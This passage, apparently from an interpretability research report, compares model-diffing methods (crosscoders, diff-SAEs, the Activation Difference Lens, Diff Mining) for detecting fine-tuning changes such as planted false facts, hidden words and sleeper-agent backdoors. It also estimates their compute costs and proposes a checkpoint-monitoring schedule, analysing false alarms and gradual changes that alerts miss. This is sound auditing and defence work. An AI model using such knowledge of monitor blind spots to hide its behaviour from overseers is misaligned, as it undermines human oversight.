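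Replacing all latents closed 59% of the gap over full responses and 78% over the first nine tokens, with almost identical results for the L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders. The two crosscoders therefore capture about the same amount of the difference in behaviour, but ranking latents by relative decoder norm identifies the important ones only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The researchers split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms into two halves by rank. Over the first nine tokens, the higher-ranked half closed 50% of the gap and the lower-ranked half closed 6%. The higher-ranked half is about 2% of the dictionary, but it closed nearly two-thirds as much of the gap as all the latents together. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower-ranked one. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified the important ones, which almost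 matched the BatchTopK result over the first nine tokens.

These percentages show that the ranking finds latents that matter, but they do not show that a fixed set of directions can turn the base model into the chat model. The crosscoder computes each latent's activation from both models, so the patch also contains information about when the chat model would use the latent.

#### Why the error matters as much as the latents

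Patching in only the error closed slightly more of the gap than replacing all the latents when measured over full responses, but much less over the first nine tokens.

Two complementary patches can each close about 60% of the gap in KL divergence between the models. For small differences, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance between the activations, measured by their effect on the output. The full difference between the models' activations is the sum of the part the latents reconstruct and the part they miss. If these parts were equally large and perpendicular, adding either one would close half the gap. If they were equally large but pointed slightly the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.2, each would close 58%. The results are therefore what we would expect if the dictionary captured about half of the difference. Because of the square, a patch that closes 59%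 of the gap still leaves about 64% of the distance.

The contrast between early and later tokens may arise because the chat model has to choose at the start of a reply whether to answer, refuse or ask for more information. These choices recur in many conversations and change the activations a lot, so they are likely to get their own latents. Later in the reply, the difference is probably spread over many small adjustments that depend on the topic. Each is too weak or too rare to get its own latent, but together they affect most of the tokens. An investigator interested in long responses should therefore also examine the tokens where the reconstruction error has the largest effect.

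### The Activation Difference Lens

Some of the same information is available without a dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens, which Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues introduced, averages the difference between two models' activations over text unrelated to the fine-tuning. For the token at position $j$ in each of $N$ texts,

$$\bar{\delta}_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x_{n,j}^B-x_{n,j}^A\big)$$

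The researchers computed this average difference for the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, at a middle layer. They then translated each average into words with the logit lens and Patchscope. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the vector, skipping the layers in between. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt that has the model repeat a token, and records what the model predicts. The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding the average difference to its activations.

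They tested the lens on 33 models with planted behaviours and 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models were of the same four kinds used to test Delta-Crosscoder: twenty with false facts, six trained on bad advice, six with a hidden word and one with a preference for cats. The share of the top 20 Patchscope tokens that were relevant to the fine-tuning, averaged for each type of behaviour and model, ranged from 20% to 80%.

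The researchers then asked GPT-5 to work out what each model had learned, with and without the lens results. In the table below, an interaction is one prompt sent to both the base and the fine-tuned model. Another language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where a 2 meant it had identified the broad topic or purpose.

| Information given to GPT-5 | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
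|---|---|---|
| Lens results and 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Lens results only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 interactions, no lens results | 39% | 1% |

These results show that simple averages can reveal a great deal, and that the test models are unusually easy cases. Every example in a narrow fine-tuning set shares a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Ablating the average difference supported this explanation, raising the loss on fine-tuning text in all three models tested and lowering it on general text in two.

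Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts fine-tuning data. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But Llama 3.2 1B also learned the false facts less well, so its traces may have weakened partly because there was less change to detect. Broad chat-tuning left little or no trace.

An average is also unlikely to reveal a rare behaviour. If a new feature has strength 10 but is active on one token in 10,000, it adds only 0.001 to the average difference. A dictionary trained on enough relevant text could give such a feature its own latent. Still, the lens is the natural baseline for narrow fine-tuning, and Delta-Crosscoder did only about as well overall.

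### Comparing only outputs or weights

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses token scores instead of activations. At each position in a sample of web text, the method lists the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised the most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. A model trained on false facts about cakes may give "cake" a higher score even in text about something else. If the probability of "cake" rises from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, hardly any generated text would contain the word, but the increase is visible in the scores.

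On models with false facts, this method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, whether the training data contained no unrelated text or twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text. Agents that received its tokens also did better. On models with many planted biases, it found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases. Two of the researchers, Minder and Dumas, also led the work on BatchTopK crosscoders and contributed to the work on the lens, so these results are unlikely to be due to bias in favour of a rival method.

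The method can also group tokens that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, one group was about baking and another about programming. A third was almost all word fragments in capital letters, from the headings of the training documents. So simple methods can also detect real but irrelevant side effects of training, and a control fine-tune is as useful for them as for a crosscoder.

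Kempf and colleagues compared two methods that use only the models' written answers. In one, a language model describes the differences. In the other, a separate model reads both sets of answers, and an SAE on that model shows which latents fire more often for one set. The two methods were about equally accurate, but the SAE's descriptions tended to be about particular tokens or formatting. This is not evidence against SAEs trained on the compared models, because this SAE analysed the text and not the process that produced it.

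Neither method detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. Both instead found that its answers had become shorter and poorer, which was a real side effect of the fine-tuning. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to the test prompts, so no method restricted to those answers could have found it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have revealed it, but they did not test this.

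Petrowitsch and colleagues compared differences in weights, activations and outputs on the same scale by turning each difference into a ranked list of tokens. Their strongest method takes the main directions in the weight difference and estimates how each would affect the final layer. It placed a word for the hidden behaviour among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing outputs worked as well as any other method on the ordinary backdoors, but every method failed in at least one setting. The scores also depend on a target word chosen in advance. An auditor would not have that word and would have to recognise the important token in the list.

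Small differences between such scores may be noise, because the agents and graders are inconsistent. In the study of the lens, the grader's scores varied slightly even for the same base model. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, runs its investigating agent 16 times for each combination of model and tools to get reliable estimates.

Neither Kocher and colleagues nor Petrowitsch and colleagues included a crosscoder or a diff-SAE, so it is unclear how often a dictionary finds something these baselines miss. A dictionary seems unnecessary for naming the topic of a narrow fine-tune, but it is more useful when there are many changes to separate. A list of tokens related to refusal could hardly show that Gemma's chat model has separate latents for requests for dangerous instructions and for hostile stereotypes, or where in a conversation each one fires. Investigators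 should therefore run the simple methods first and report what the dictionary finds beyond them.

### A new feature or an old one in new contexts

A latent can pass all of these tests without showing that the model learned a new concept, because it may represent one that the base model already had but used in other contexts. Some of Minder and colleagues' 109 pairs of similar exclusive latents appear to be examples, since the two latents in each of these pairs fire mainly in different contexts. The researchers identified these pairs by counting how often one latent exceeded 70% of the pair's maximum activation while the other stayed below 30%.

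Distinguishing the two cases requires testing the base model on a large, varied sample of text where the latent does not fire. The test looks for passages where the base model's activations point strongly along the latent's decoder vector. If these passages share a theme, the base model probably already had the feature, and fine-tuning extended its use. For example, the base model might use the direction for news reports about bombings, and fine-tuning might extend it to dangerous requests.

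Finding no such passages is less conclusive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, and that dictionary methods cannot currently tell a rotated feature from a new one. It can help to train a linear probe on the base model's activations to predict where the latent will fire. If the probe fails, the base model probably doesn't contain the information in an easily readable form. Success is harder to interpret, because the probe may combine simpler features, such as "bomb" and "how to", into a category the base model never represents as a unit.

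Steering the base model provides another piece of evidence, since it shows whether the later layers already respond to the direction.

| Base model uses the direction on other text | Adding it to the base model produces the behaviour | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An old feature in new contexts |
| Yes | No | An old direction that now has a different effect on later layers |
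| No | Yes | An existing capability that the sampled text did not activate |
| No | No | A new feature, or an old one that has rotated |

Knowing whether a feature has changed is not enough to tell whether the model's computation has changed, because a latent describes the state of only one layer. The latent may fire more often because the layers before it compute something new, or because they apply the same computation to an input that has changed further upstream. Later layers may also respond differently to the same latent, which is why relative indirect effect and relative decoder norm can disagree.

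The patching experiment cannot detect changes in the later layers because it always uses the chat model's versions of them. Copying in all of the chat model's activations would close 100% of the gap, however much fine-tuning had changed those layers. The 59% and 78% therefore refer only to the difference built up by layer 13. The reverse patch, which runs the chat model's activations through the base model's later layers, would show how much the rest of the network contributes. Repeating both patches at other layers could narrow down where the change arises, but explaining how the model produces it would require tracing the computation through those layers' attention and feed-forward weights.

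## What each procedure costs and how the cost can be spread

Comparing checkpoints with a dictionary takes compute to run the model, collect its activations and train the dictionary, disk space if the developer keeps the activations, and time to label and read the latents. For one layer of a medium-sized model, the compute is tiny compared with pretraining, but it can exceed that of the fine-tuning run being studied. For most comparisons, reading the latents costs more than the compute.

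### Counting the operations

A model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Collecting activations at a middle layer takes about $N$ operations per token, because a developer can stop the model halfway. Training takes about $6N$ per token, because the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. These estimates leave out the comparisons between tokens in the attention layers, which become significant in long contexts.

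The same rule applies to a dictionary. With $F$ latents, $M$ checkpoints and activations of width $d$, the encoder and decoder each have $MdF$ weights. At six operations per weight, training takes $12MdF$ operations per token. A comparison at one middle layer, with $T$ tokens, therefore costs

$$C = T\,M\,(N + 12\,d\,F)$$

The factor of 12 is slightly too high, because training a dictionary does not require gradients for the activations themselves, but the formula still agrees well with a measured case. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs trained on every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. For an SAE with about 131,000 latents, a training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips, which the paper reports as 50.8% of the chips' maximum speed. The formula gives 52% for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions.

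Both terms scale with $M$, so adding checkpoints doesn't change the split of compute between collecting activations and training the dictionary. Collecting takes more compute than training when $12dF < N$. A typical transformer with $L$ layers has about $12Ld^2$ parameters outside its embeddings, so the condition becomes $F < Ld$. Training a middle-layer dictionary therefore takes more compute than collecting the activations only if the dictionary has more latents per dimension than the model has layers.

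### A worked example

The table assumes a model with 7 billion parameters and activations of width 4,096. The dictionary has 32,768 latents and trains on 400 million tokens from one middle layer. Collecting activations takes $7\times10^9$ operations per token per checkpoint, and training takes $1.6\times10^9$. For a warm start, the table assumes a twentieth of the tokens, the upper limit that Xu and colleagues give for their later SAEs. The fixed dictionary is applied to 1 million tokens and needs no training, so its own computation is little more than running the encoder.

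| Procedure | Tokens | Collecting | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-checkpoint crosscoder | 400 million | $5.6\times10^{18}$ | $1.3\times10^{18}$ | $6.9\times10^{18}$ |
| Fresh SAE on one checkpoint | 400 million | $2.8\times10^{18}$ | $6.4\times10^{17}$ | $3.4\times10^{18}$ |
| Warm start on one checkpoint | 20 million | $1.4\times10^{17}$ | $3.2\times10^{16}$ | $1.7\times10^{17}$ |
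| Fixed dictionary, one reading | 1 million | $7.0\times10^{15}$ | $2.7\times10^{14}$ | $7.3\times10^{15}$ |

Running the two models takes about four-fifths of the crosscoder's compute. A diff-SAE has only one set of decoder vectors, but it needs the same activations, so it saves just a tenth of the total.

Pretraining this model on 2 trillion tokens takes $8.4\times10^{22}$ operations, and the crosscoder takes about 0.01% as many. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens takes $4.2\times10^{18}$ operations. Compared with fine-tuning, a crosscoder that compares the model before and after takes 1.6 times as many operations, the warm start takes 4% as many, and a reading through a fixed dictionary takes 0.2% as many.

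The simple baselines take even less compute. The Activation Difference Lens uses only 50,000 tokens per checkpoint, which for two checkpoints of this model takes about $7\times10^{14}$ operations, a ten-thousandth of what the crosscoder takes. Running the lens before training a dictionary therefore adds very little compute.

### More layers, latents or checkpoints

The next table changes one part of the example at a time. The crosscoders have two checkpoints unless stated otherwise.

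| Setup | Total | Compared with the example | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crosscoder in the example | $6.9\times10^{18}$ | 1 | 0.008% |
| A separate crosscoder at each of 32 layers | $5.2\times10^{19}$ | 7.6 | 0.06% |
| About a million latents | $4.7\times10^{19}$ | 6.8 | 0.06% |
| About a million latents, 16 billion tokens | $1.9\times10^{21}$ | 270 | 2.2% |
| One crosscoder for 100 checkpoints | $3.4\times10^{20}$ | 50 | 0.4% |
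| An SAE carried through 100 checkpoints | $2.0\times10^{19}$ | 3.0 | 0.02% |
| A fixed dictionary read at 100 checkpoints | $4.2\times10^{18}$ | 0.6 | 0.005% |

Covering all 32 layers takes less than eight times as much compute as covering one, because a single full pass through the model supplies the activations for every layer. Using a million latents takes about as much compute as covering all 32 layers, if the number of tokens stays the same. But larger dictionaries are usually trained on more text. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for the smallest SAEs, with about 16,000 latents, and 16 billion for those with a million. At 16 billion tokens, training the crosscoder takes over 2% of the pretraining compute. The example's 400 million tokens is at the low end of what published work uses, so a developer who wants a dictionary of Gemma Scope's quality should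 expect to use at least ten times as much compute.

Memory also becomes a problem with 100 checkpoints. A crosscoder has $2MdF$ weights, which is about 540 million for two checkpoints but 27 billion for 100, nearly four times as many as the model being studied. Training with the usual optimiser requires four 32-bit numbers per weight, or about 430 gigabytes, far more than one GPU holds. A warm start needs memory for only one SAE at a time, regardless of the number of checkpoints.

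Ge and colleagues had this problem with 32 checkpoints. By the same formula, their crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B has 8.6 billion weights, more than the model itself. They divided the checkpoints among several processes and summed the encoders' contributions across them. Each process reads from disk, encodes and decodes only the activations of its own checkpoints. The formula gives $2.2\times10^{20}$ operations for this crosscoder, just under 2% of the model's pretraining compute. For Pythia-160M with their largest dictionary, the share is about 9%, because the dictionary is large relative to the model. The share of pretraining compute measured on a small research model can therefore be higher than the share for a large model.

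The compute and memory required grow faster if the dictionary has to grow with the number of checkpoints. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe the equivalent problem for dictionaries that span several layers, where both the parameters and the operations grow with the square of the number of layers. Sparse kernels, which are programs that skip the decoder vectors of inactive latents, reduce the growth in operations to roughly linear. The number of parameters still grows with the square, so the researchers split the decoder weights across many devices.

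For some shared dictionaries, computation grows with the square of the number of models, even if the dictionary's size is fixed. *SPARC* (2025), which compares models that process images or text, uses the latent activations computed from each model to reconstruct every model's activations. Two models require four reconstructions, and 100 models would require 10,000, whereas a crosscoder for 100 models would need 100.

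### Storing activations or computing them again

An activation takes up thousands of times as much space as the token that produced it. At 32-bit precision, a vector of width 4,096 takes 16 kilobytes, so the two checkpoints in the worked example produce about 13 terabytes of activations, or half that at 16-bit precision. Ge and colleagues' 32 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B would produce about 210 terabytes at 16 bits.

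Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations, which took up about 20 pebibytes, or 20,000 tebibytes (TiB), across the whole project. Eight billion activations from one position in Gemma 2 9B took up about 100 TiB. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times the earlier project's total, for the successor project, which covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

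Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again, so storage saves money if the chance of needing the same activations again is more than about one in ten. In research that chance is high, because training with a second seed, trying another sparsity level or fixing a bug would each require them. They suggest computing the activations during training instead when disk space is limited, when disks are slow, or when the developer knows the settings in advance and won't need to change them.

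Disk speed matters because a dictionary processes each activation quickly. Lieberum and colleagues had to read more than 1 gibibyte per second to keep a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B supplied with activations. A crosscoder reads more data per token but also does proportionally more computation, so by the formula it needs about the same reading speed as an SAE with the same number of latents. A larger dictionary can use a slower disk because it spends longer on each activation.

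Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share one server that keeps a buffer of batches in memory, which avoids a lot of repeated data reading. Jobs that run at different speeds may see different data in a different order, so two runs meant to compare random seeds may also differ in data order.

*Llama Scope* (2024) generates activations while the SAE trains instead of saving them first. With this approach, a single A100 data-centre GPU is enough to train SAEs on an 8-billion-parameter model. Saving the activations would have required about 2 terabytes of disk space and a read speed of 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that training several dictionaries at the same position means generating the same activations several times.

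### Reported training times

Bayazit and colleagues used one A100 to train their crosscoders for models with about a billion parameters. Training took about 6 hours for two checkpoints and closer to 12 for three. For two checkpoints of Pythia-1B, the formula gives $1.1\times10^{18}$ operations. The GPU could finish these in an hour at its peak speed, so it ran at about 17% of peak. At the same rate, the crosscoder in the worked example would take about a day and a half to train.

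According to the formula, adding a third checkpoint should increase the computation by half, but the reported training time doubled. Operation counts are therefore useful for estimating the order of magnitude of the training time, but less reliable for the exact figure. For their full study, Bayazit and colleagues trained nine crosscoders on pairs of checkpoints and three on triplets, each with three random seeds. If every run took the time they report, the total was about 270 GPU hours.

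The TinyStories replication took under an hour on one RTX 4090, including fine-tuning the sleeper agent and training every dictionary. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on an A100, and evaluating it took ten minutes. A Gemma Scope SAE with 131,000 latents would also take about a day to train on its 8 billion tokens, using eight TPU chips at 45 milliseconds per step.

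The whole Gemma Scope project used over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 took about $3\times10^{23}$ operations, so the project took at least $6\times10^{22}$, roughly 9,000 times as many as the crosscoder in the worked example. It took so many because the main release covers more than 400 combinations of model, position and dictionary size, most of them at several sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000 SAEs. A developer who wants to know what changed at one layer needs very little of that compute.

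#### Do crosscoders use compute efficiently?

Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder covering all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate SAEs. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Training one crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute as training 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, so the SAEs have 18 times as many latents in total for the same compute. The crosscoder can represent a feature shared by all layers with one latent instead of 18, but in this comparison that did not make up for having fewer latents.

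The factor of two may not hold for checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints often have more in common than distant layers do, so a shared latent should save more. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, which matched 32 separate SAEs with about the same training compute, is some evidence of this. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they didn't look for the best dictionary size at each compute budget, so smaller SAEs might have done as well with less compute.

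Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save compute by letting each latent cover only a few neighbouring layers. The result performed about as well as a smaller crosscoder that covered every layer with the same compute. Limiting each latent to a few neighbouring checkpoints might also save compute, but there's little reason to expect it to beat training a smaller dictionary.

### Cheaper dictionary training

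In the worked example, training the dictionary takes only 19% of the crosscoder's compute, and running the models takes the rest. Faster dictionary training helps much more when the dictionary is large. With a million latents, training accounts for 88% of the total. Eliminating the decoder's compute would then cut the total by about 44%, and sparse kernels come close to this when few latents are active.

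Another way to save compute is to train fewer dictionaries. Developers often train several SAEs at different sparsity levels because they don't know beforehand which level will be most useful. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) replaces them with one SAE. The loss sums the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest latent, the two strongest, and so on up to $k$, so the SAE learns to work at every level. Including only every eighth of these errors made no visible difference to quality, and a training step took almost exactly as long as one for an ordinary TopK SAE. A crosscoder trained this way could be used to check, without retraining, whether a reported change depends on the sparsity level, but the paper's experiments cover only SAEs.

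McDougall and colleagues reduced training by starting from dictionaries they already had. For the chat versions of the Gemma 3 models, they continued training the base models' SAEs on the chat models' replies, and they report faster convergence. They also used single-layer SAEs to build dictionaries that span several layers. Simply joining the SAEs produced many duplicate latents, so for each latent they selected from an early layer, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers.

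A checkpoint crosscoder could start in a similar way, with the decoder vectors of an existing base-model SAE copied to both checkpoints. Every latent would start out shared, as in Minder and colleagues' initialisation, but would already be close to a useful direction. If this cut training to a twentieth of the tokens, the crosscoder in the example would need about $3.4\times10^{17}$ operations. It is an open question whether it would still find features that the old SAE lacks, since existing latents would have to be repurposed to represent them.

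### Labelling and reading latents

Automatic labelling can take as much compute as training the dictionary. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate each latent from ten passages with 100 tokens of context, or roughly 1,500 tokens per latent including the instructions. A labelling model with 70 billion parameters, like the one Minder and colleagues used, would need about $2\times10^{14}$ operations per latent. Labelling all 32,768 latents in the worked example would take $6.9\times10^{18}$ operations, the same as training the entire crosscoder. Testing each description on new passages would at least double the compute for labelling.

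Most comparisons need labels only for the latents that may have changed. The next table applies the same prompt length to several lists of latents from earlier studies, and assumes that a person needs five minutes per latent to read its examples and judge a description.

| List of latents | Number | Tokens to label | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every latent in the worked example | 32,768 | 49 million | 2,700 |
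| Interpretable reserved latents, Llama–Qwen DFC | over 9,000 | 14 million | 750 |
| Chat-exclusive latents, L1 crosscoder for Gemma | 3,176 | 5 million | 260 |
| The DFC latents that Claude flagged | 602 | 0.9 million | 50 |
| Chat-exclusive latents, BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma | 134 | 0.2 million | 11 |
| Top ten per checkpoint for one task, three checkpoints | at most 30 | 0.05 million | 2.5 |

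Reading the L1 list takes about 250 hours more than reading the BatchTopK list, although the two crosscoders take about the same compute to train. Most of the extra time would be spent reading false differences. Latent Scaling can remove many of them beforehand. On 50 million tokens, it would take about a tenth of the compute needed for the crosscoder in the worked example, nearly all of it to run the two models. In the Gemma L1 crosscoder, it filtered out 2,132 latents, which would have taken almost 180 hours to read.

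Xu and colleagues labelled their latents by hand and say that this limits scale. Bayazit and colleagues kept the work manageable by labelling only the ten latents with the largest effect on a task at each checkpoint. This is efficient when the investigator knows which task matters, but it misses changes that do not affect that task.

### Reusing activations

Once the activations are on disk, each further dictionary requires only the compute to train it. In the worked example, five crosscoders with different seeds would take $3.4\times10^{19}$ operations if each run computed its own activations, but only $1.2\times10^{19}$, about a third as many, with stored activations. Checking which latents depend on the seed therefore takes less compute than the total for the first crosscoder suggests. A null comparison between neighbouring checkpoints takes more, because at least one of the two needs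 new activations.

*SPARC* also stores each model's activations once and trains only on the stored copies. It says training takes little time compared with extracting activations, but doesn't report how long extraction takes. The formula supports this claim for large models with modest dictionaries, but contradicts it when the dictionary has more latents per dimension than the model has layers.

A developer who compares many fine-tuned models with the same base model can reuse the base model's activations on text that all the comparisons share. Each new crosscoder then takes $4.1\times10^{18}$ operations instead of $6.9\times10^{18}$. The developer still has to run the base model on any text specific to one fine-tune.

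Another option is to train one crosscoder on the base model and all of its fine-tuned versions together. For ten versions, this takes $3.8\times10^{19}$ operations, compared with $6.9\times10^{19}$ for ten separate crosscoders. If the separate crosscoders share stored activations, however, they require only $4.4\times10^{19}$, so the joint crosscoder saves little computation. Its training also can't begin until all ten versions exist.

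### When a one-off investment pays

Suppose procedure A has a one-off cost $S$ and then costs $a$ per comparison, while procedure B costs $b$ per comparison with nothing up front. If $b$ is larger than $a$, A becomes cheaper once the number of comparisons $n$ satisfies

$$n > \frac{S}{b-a}$$

For a fixed dictionary in the worked example, $S$ is the compute needed to train the fresh SAE, $3.4\times10^{18}$, and $a$ is $7.3\times10^{15}$. Training a new crosscoder for every comparison gives $b = 6.9\times10^{18}$. The break-even point is 0.5 comparisons, so the fixed dictionary takes less compute even for a single comparison. If the developer instead trains the SAE on 8 billion tokens, as Lieberum and colleagues did for most of theirs, $S$ rises to $6.9\times10^{19}$ and the break-even point is ten comparisons. For a model with a suitable public dictionary, such as Gemma, $S$ is zero.

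These figures compare only costs. A fixed dictionary can miss features that a crosscoder would find, so the saving is worthwhile only if the dictionary captures the features needed to answer the question.

Fixed dictionaries also take more computation when latents are rare. A latent that fires on one token in a million would fire about once in the example's 1-million-token sample. To see it fire 100 times, the developer would have to process 100 million tokens, which takes $7.3\times10^{17}$ operations. This is about a tenth of the computation for a new crosscoder and four times that for the warm start in the example. Using text chosen to activate the latent would take less computation, but the developer has to know what the latent responds to.

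A fixed dictionary also becomes stale as the model changes. One can measure the error at every checkpoint and refresh the dictionary with a warm start only when the error rises. If a reading costs $r$, a refresh costs $w$, and a fraction $p$ of the readings lead to a refresh, the average cost per checkpoint is

$$\bar{c} = r + p\,w$$

With $r = 7.3\times10^{15}$, $w = 1.7\times10^{17}$ and a refresh at one checkpoint in ten, the average compute per checkpoint is $2.4\times10^{16}$, a seventh of what a warm start at every checkpoint would use. Once more than about 4% of the readings lead to a refresh, the refreshes use more compute than the readings. Training a trial copy on 5 million tokens, as Kissane and colleagues did for Mistral, would use about as much compute as six readings, so it makes sense only after the error has risen.

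Xu and colleagues' published schedule for Pythia-410M uses warm starts to train SAEs on 57 checkpoints. The first SAE used 300 million tokens, and the other 56 together used 800 million. Training all 57 from scratch would have taken 17 billion tokens, about 15 times the warm-started total. The later SAEs together still used more than twice as many tokens as the first, so choosing fewer checkpoints saves more than shortening the initial training.

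Labels from one comparison can be reused in later ones. With a fixed dictionary, a developer labels the latents once and then rereads only those whose firing changes sharply. If a new dictionary is warm-started from the old one, some labels may no longer fit. Every new crosscoder has new latents, so the developer has to label them from scratch. Reading latents takes much more time than training, so reusing labels is a stronger reason to keep a dictionary than saving compute.

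### Frontier-scale models

When collecting dominates the compute, the share of pretraining that a dictionary takes doesn't depend on the model's size. For a model pretrained on $D$ tokens, it is approximately

$$\frac{C}{6ND} \approx \frac{M\,T}{6D}$$

With two checkpoints, 400 million dictionary-training tokens and 2 trillion pretraining tokens, the added compute is 0.007% of pretraining compute, whether the model has 7 billion parameters or 700 billion. The main uncertainty is how much larger the dictionary and its token count must be for a larger model, which probably represents more features.

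OpenAI trained its SAE for GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many as in the worked example. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's pretraining token count, but if it was 15 trillion, collecting the SAE's activations took about 0.15% of the pretraining compute. Training the SAE's 2.1 million latents would take another $3.4\times10^{21}$ operations for every 1,000 dimensions of activation width, or less with sparse kernels, but OpenAI has not published the width either. Anthropic has not disclosed the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, for which Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries. Outsiders can therefore estimate the compute these dictionaries took as a share of pretraining, but not in absolute terms.

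Google's figures are more complete but cover smaller models. Gemma Scope 2 contains over a trillion trained parameters in total, for models with at most 27 billion parameters. Each of its dictionaries covers a single checkpoint rather than a series. The largest model that Ge and colleagues followed through pretraining had 6.9 billion parameters, so cost estimates for a long series at frontier scale are extrapolated from much smaller models.

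Storage would be a serious constraint at that scale. If each activation had 10,000 dimensions, 136 billion of them would take up 2.7 petabytes at 16 bits per value, for each layer of each checkpoint. Computing the activations during training, as *Llama Scope* does, would avoid storing them, but each repeated run would then need another pass through a very expensive model.

One dictionary can be used for many comparisons, as Wang and colleagues did with their SAE. Reading all of its latents at five minutes each would take 175,000 hours, but they ranked the latents and reduced the number to read to 1,000.

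## Running the comparison routinely during training

A developer could read every saved checkpoint through the fixed dictionary, and use the warm start and the crosscoder only when there is a reason to. This schedule is a proposal based on the evidence so far, not established practice. Compute is a minor obstacle, since a hundred readings in the worked example take less compute than one crosscoder. The harder problem is that thousands of latents at a hundred checkpoints produce more alerts than anyone can read.

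### A proposed schedule

| When | What to run | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Before a training stage | Nothing yet: choose the dictionary, the text and the latents to watch | Stops the developer from choosing whichever latents happened to move |
| Every saved checkpoint | A fixed-dictionary reading, linear probes and behavioural tests | Shows when known latents change |
| When unexplained variance is 25% above its reference value | A short trial warm start, then a full refresh if the copy does clearly better | Keeps the dictionary fitted to the model |
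| End of pretraining, of supervised fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning | A BatchTopK crosscoder or diff-SAE on the checkpoints before and after the stage | Finds features that the fixed dictionary lacks |

Fixed dictionaries fail early in pretraining, so a developer could start the scheduled comparisons once a dictionary trained on one checkpoint also reconstructs the next checkpoint's activations well.

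During reinforcement learning, when the model writes much of its own training text, a developer can measure latents on recent transcripts as well as on the usual fixed text. The transcripts can show behaviour that the fixed text doesn't bring out. The two sets of measurements need separate logs. A latent for deception may become more active on the transcripts because the tasks changed, whereas an increase on the fixed text has to come from a change in the model.

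The end of a stage is a convenient time to train a crosscoder, because both checkpoints are on disk and the developer knows what the training data contained. If a new latent passes the tests, the developer can add its decoder vector to the later readings as a direction to watch, even though the fixed dictionary has no latent for it. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder for Claude 3 Sonnet is some precedent for this step, but it was research and not part of a release process. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not yet applied its newer design, the DFC, to frontier models.

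### The false-alarm problem

Suppose the log covers 32,768 latents at 100 checkpoints, and that ordinary drift has a 0.1% chance of pushing a latent past its alert limit at any one reading. The expected number of false alerts is

$$32{,}768\times100\times0.001\approx3{,}277$$

or about 33 per checkpoint. At five minutes each, reading them would take nearly three hours per checkpoint. If ten real changes also raise one alert each, only about one alert in 330 is real, and someone who has dismissed 300 in a row will probably dismiss the next one too.

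A stricter limit reduces false alerts but also hides real changes. For the whole run to average one false alert, the chance of a false alert per reading has to be about one in 3.3 million. If drift followed a normal distribution, the limit would have to rise from 3.1 to 5.0 standard deviations. A real change of four standard deviations would exceed the lower limit about 82% of the time, but the higher one only about 16%.

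#### A watch-list

The developer can instead choose some latents before training and raise alerts only for those. With 50 latents on the list, the expected number of false alerts falls to five. For a model like GPT-4o, OpenAI's toxic persona latent would be an obvious choice.

A watch-list misses any change that nobody anticipated, and finding such changes is the main reason to use a dictionary. As a compromise, changes in watched latents could trigger alerts immediately, while the rest go into a ranking that someone reads at the end of each stage.

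#### A null distribution from neighbouring checkpoints

The 0.1% in the calculation is an assumption. If the true rate is 1%, there will be about 33,000 false alerts. To measure the rate, the developer can record how much each latent changes between neighbouring checkpoints while training is steady. Estimating the limit that only 0.1% of changes exceed takes about a thousand pairs of checkpoints, so a single latent's history is too short. But the developer can divide each change by that latent's typical change and pool all the latents. Twenty pairs then give about 655,000 values, about 655 of them above the limit. Pooling assumes that the scaled changes have a similar distribution for every latent, which is doubtful for latents that rarely fire, so those should have their own limit.

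Limits set this way miss gradual changes. With a 5% limit, a latent whose activation grows by 2% per checkpoint never triggers an alert, even though its activation grows 2.7-fold over 50 checkpoints. Each reading therefore also needs to be compared with the one from the first checkpoint of the stage, using a wider limit because ordinary drift accumulates too.

#### Persistence

Another option is to raise an alert only if a latent exceeds its limit at two checkpoints in a row. False alerts probably aren't independent between checkpoints, because a latent that has drifted away from its reference value tends to stay there. If half of the false alerts last until the next checkpoint, about 1,600 remain in the example, compared with about three if they were independent. The rule is therefore better at removing alerts caused by one-off disturbances than those caused by drift.

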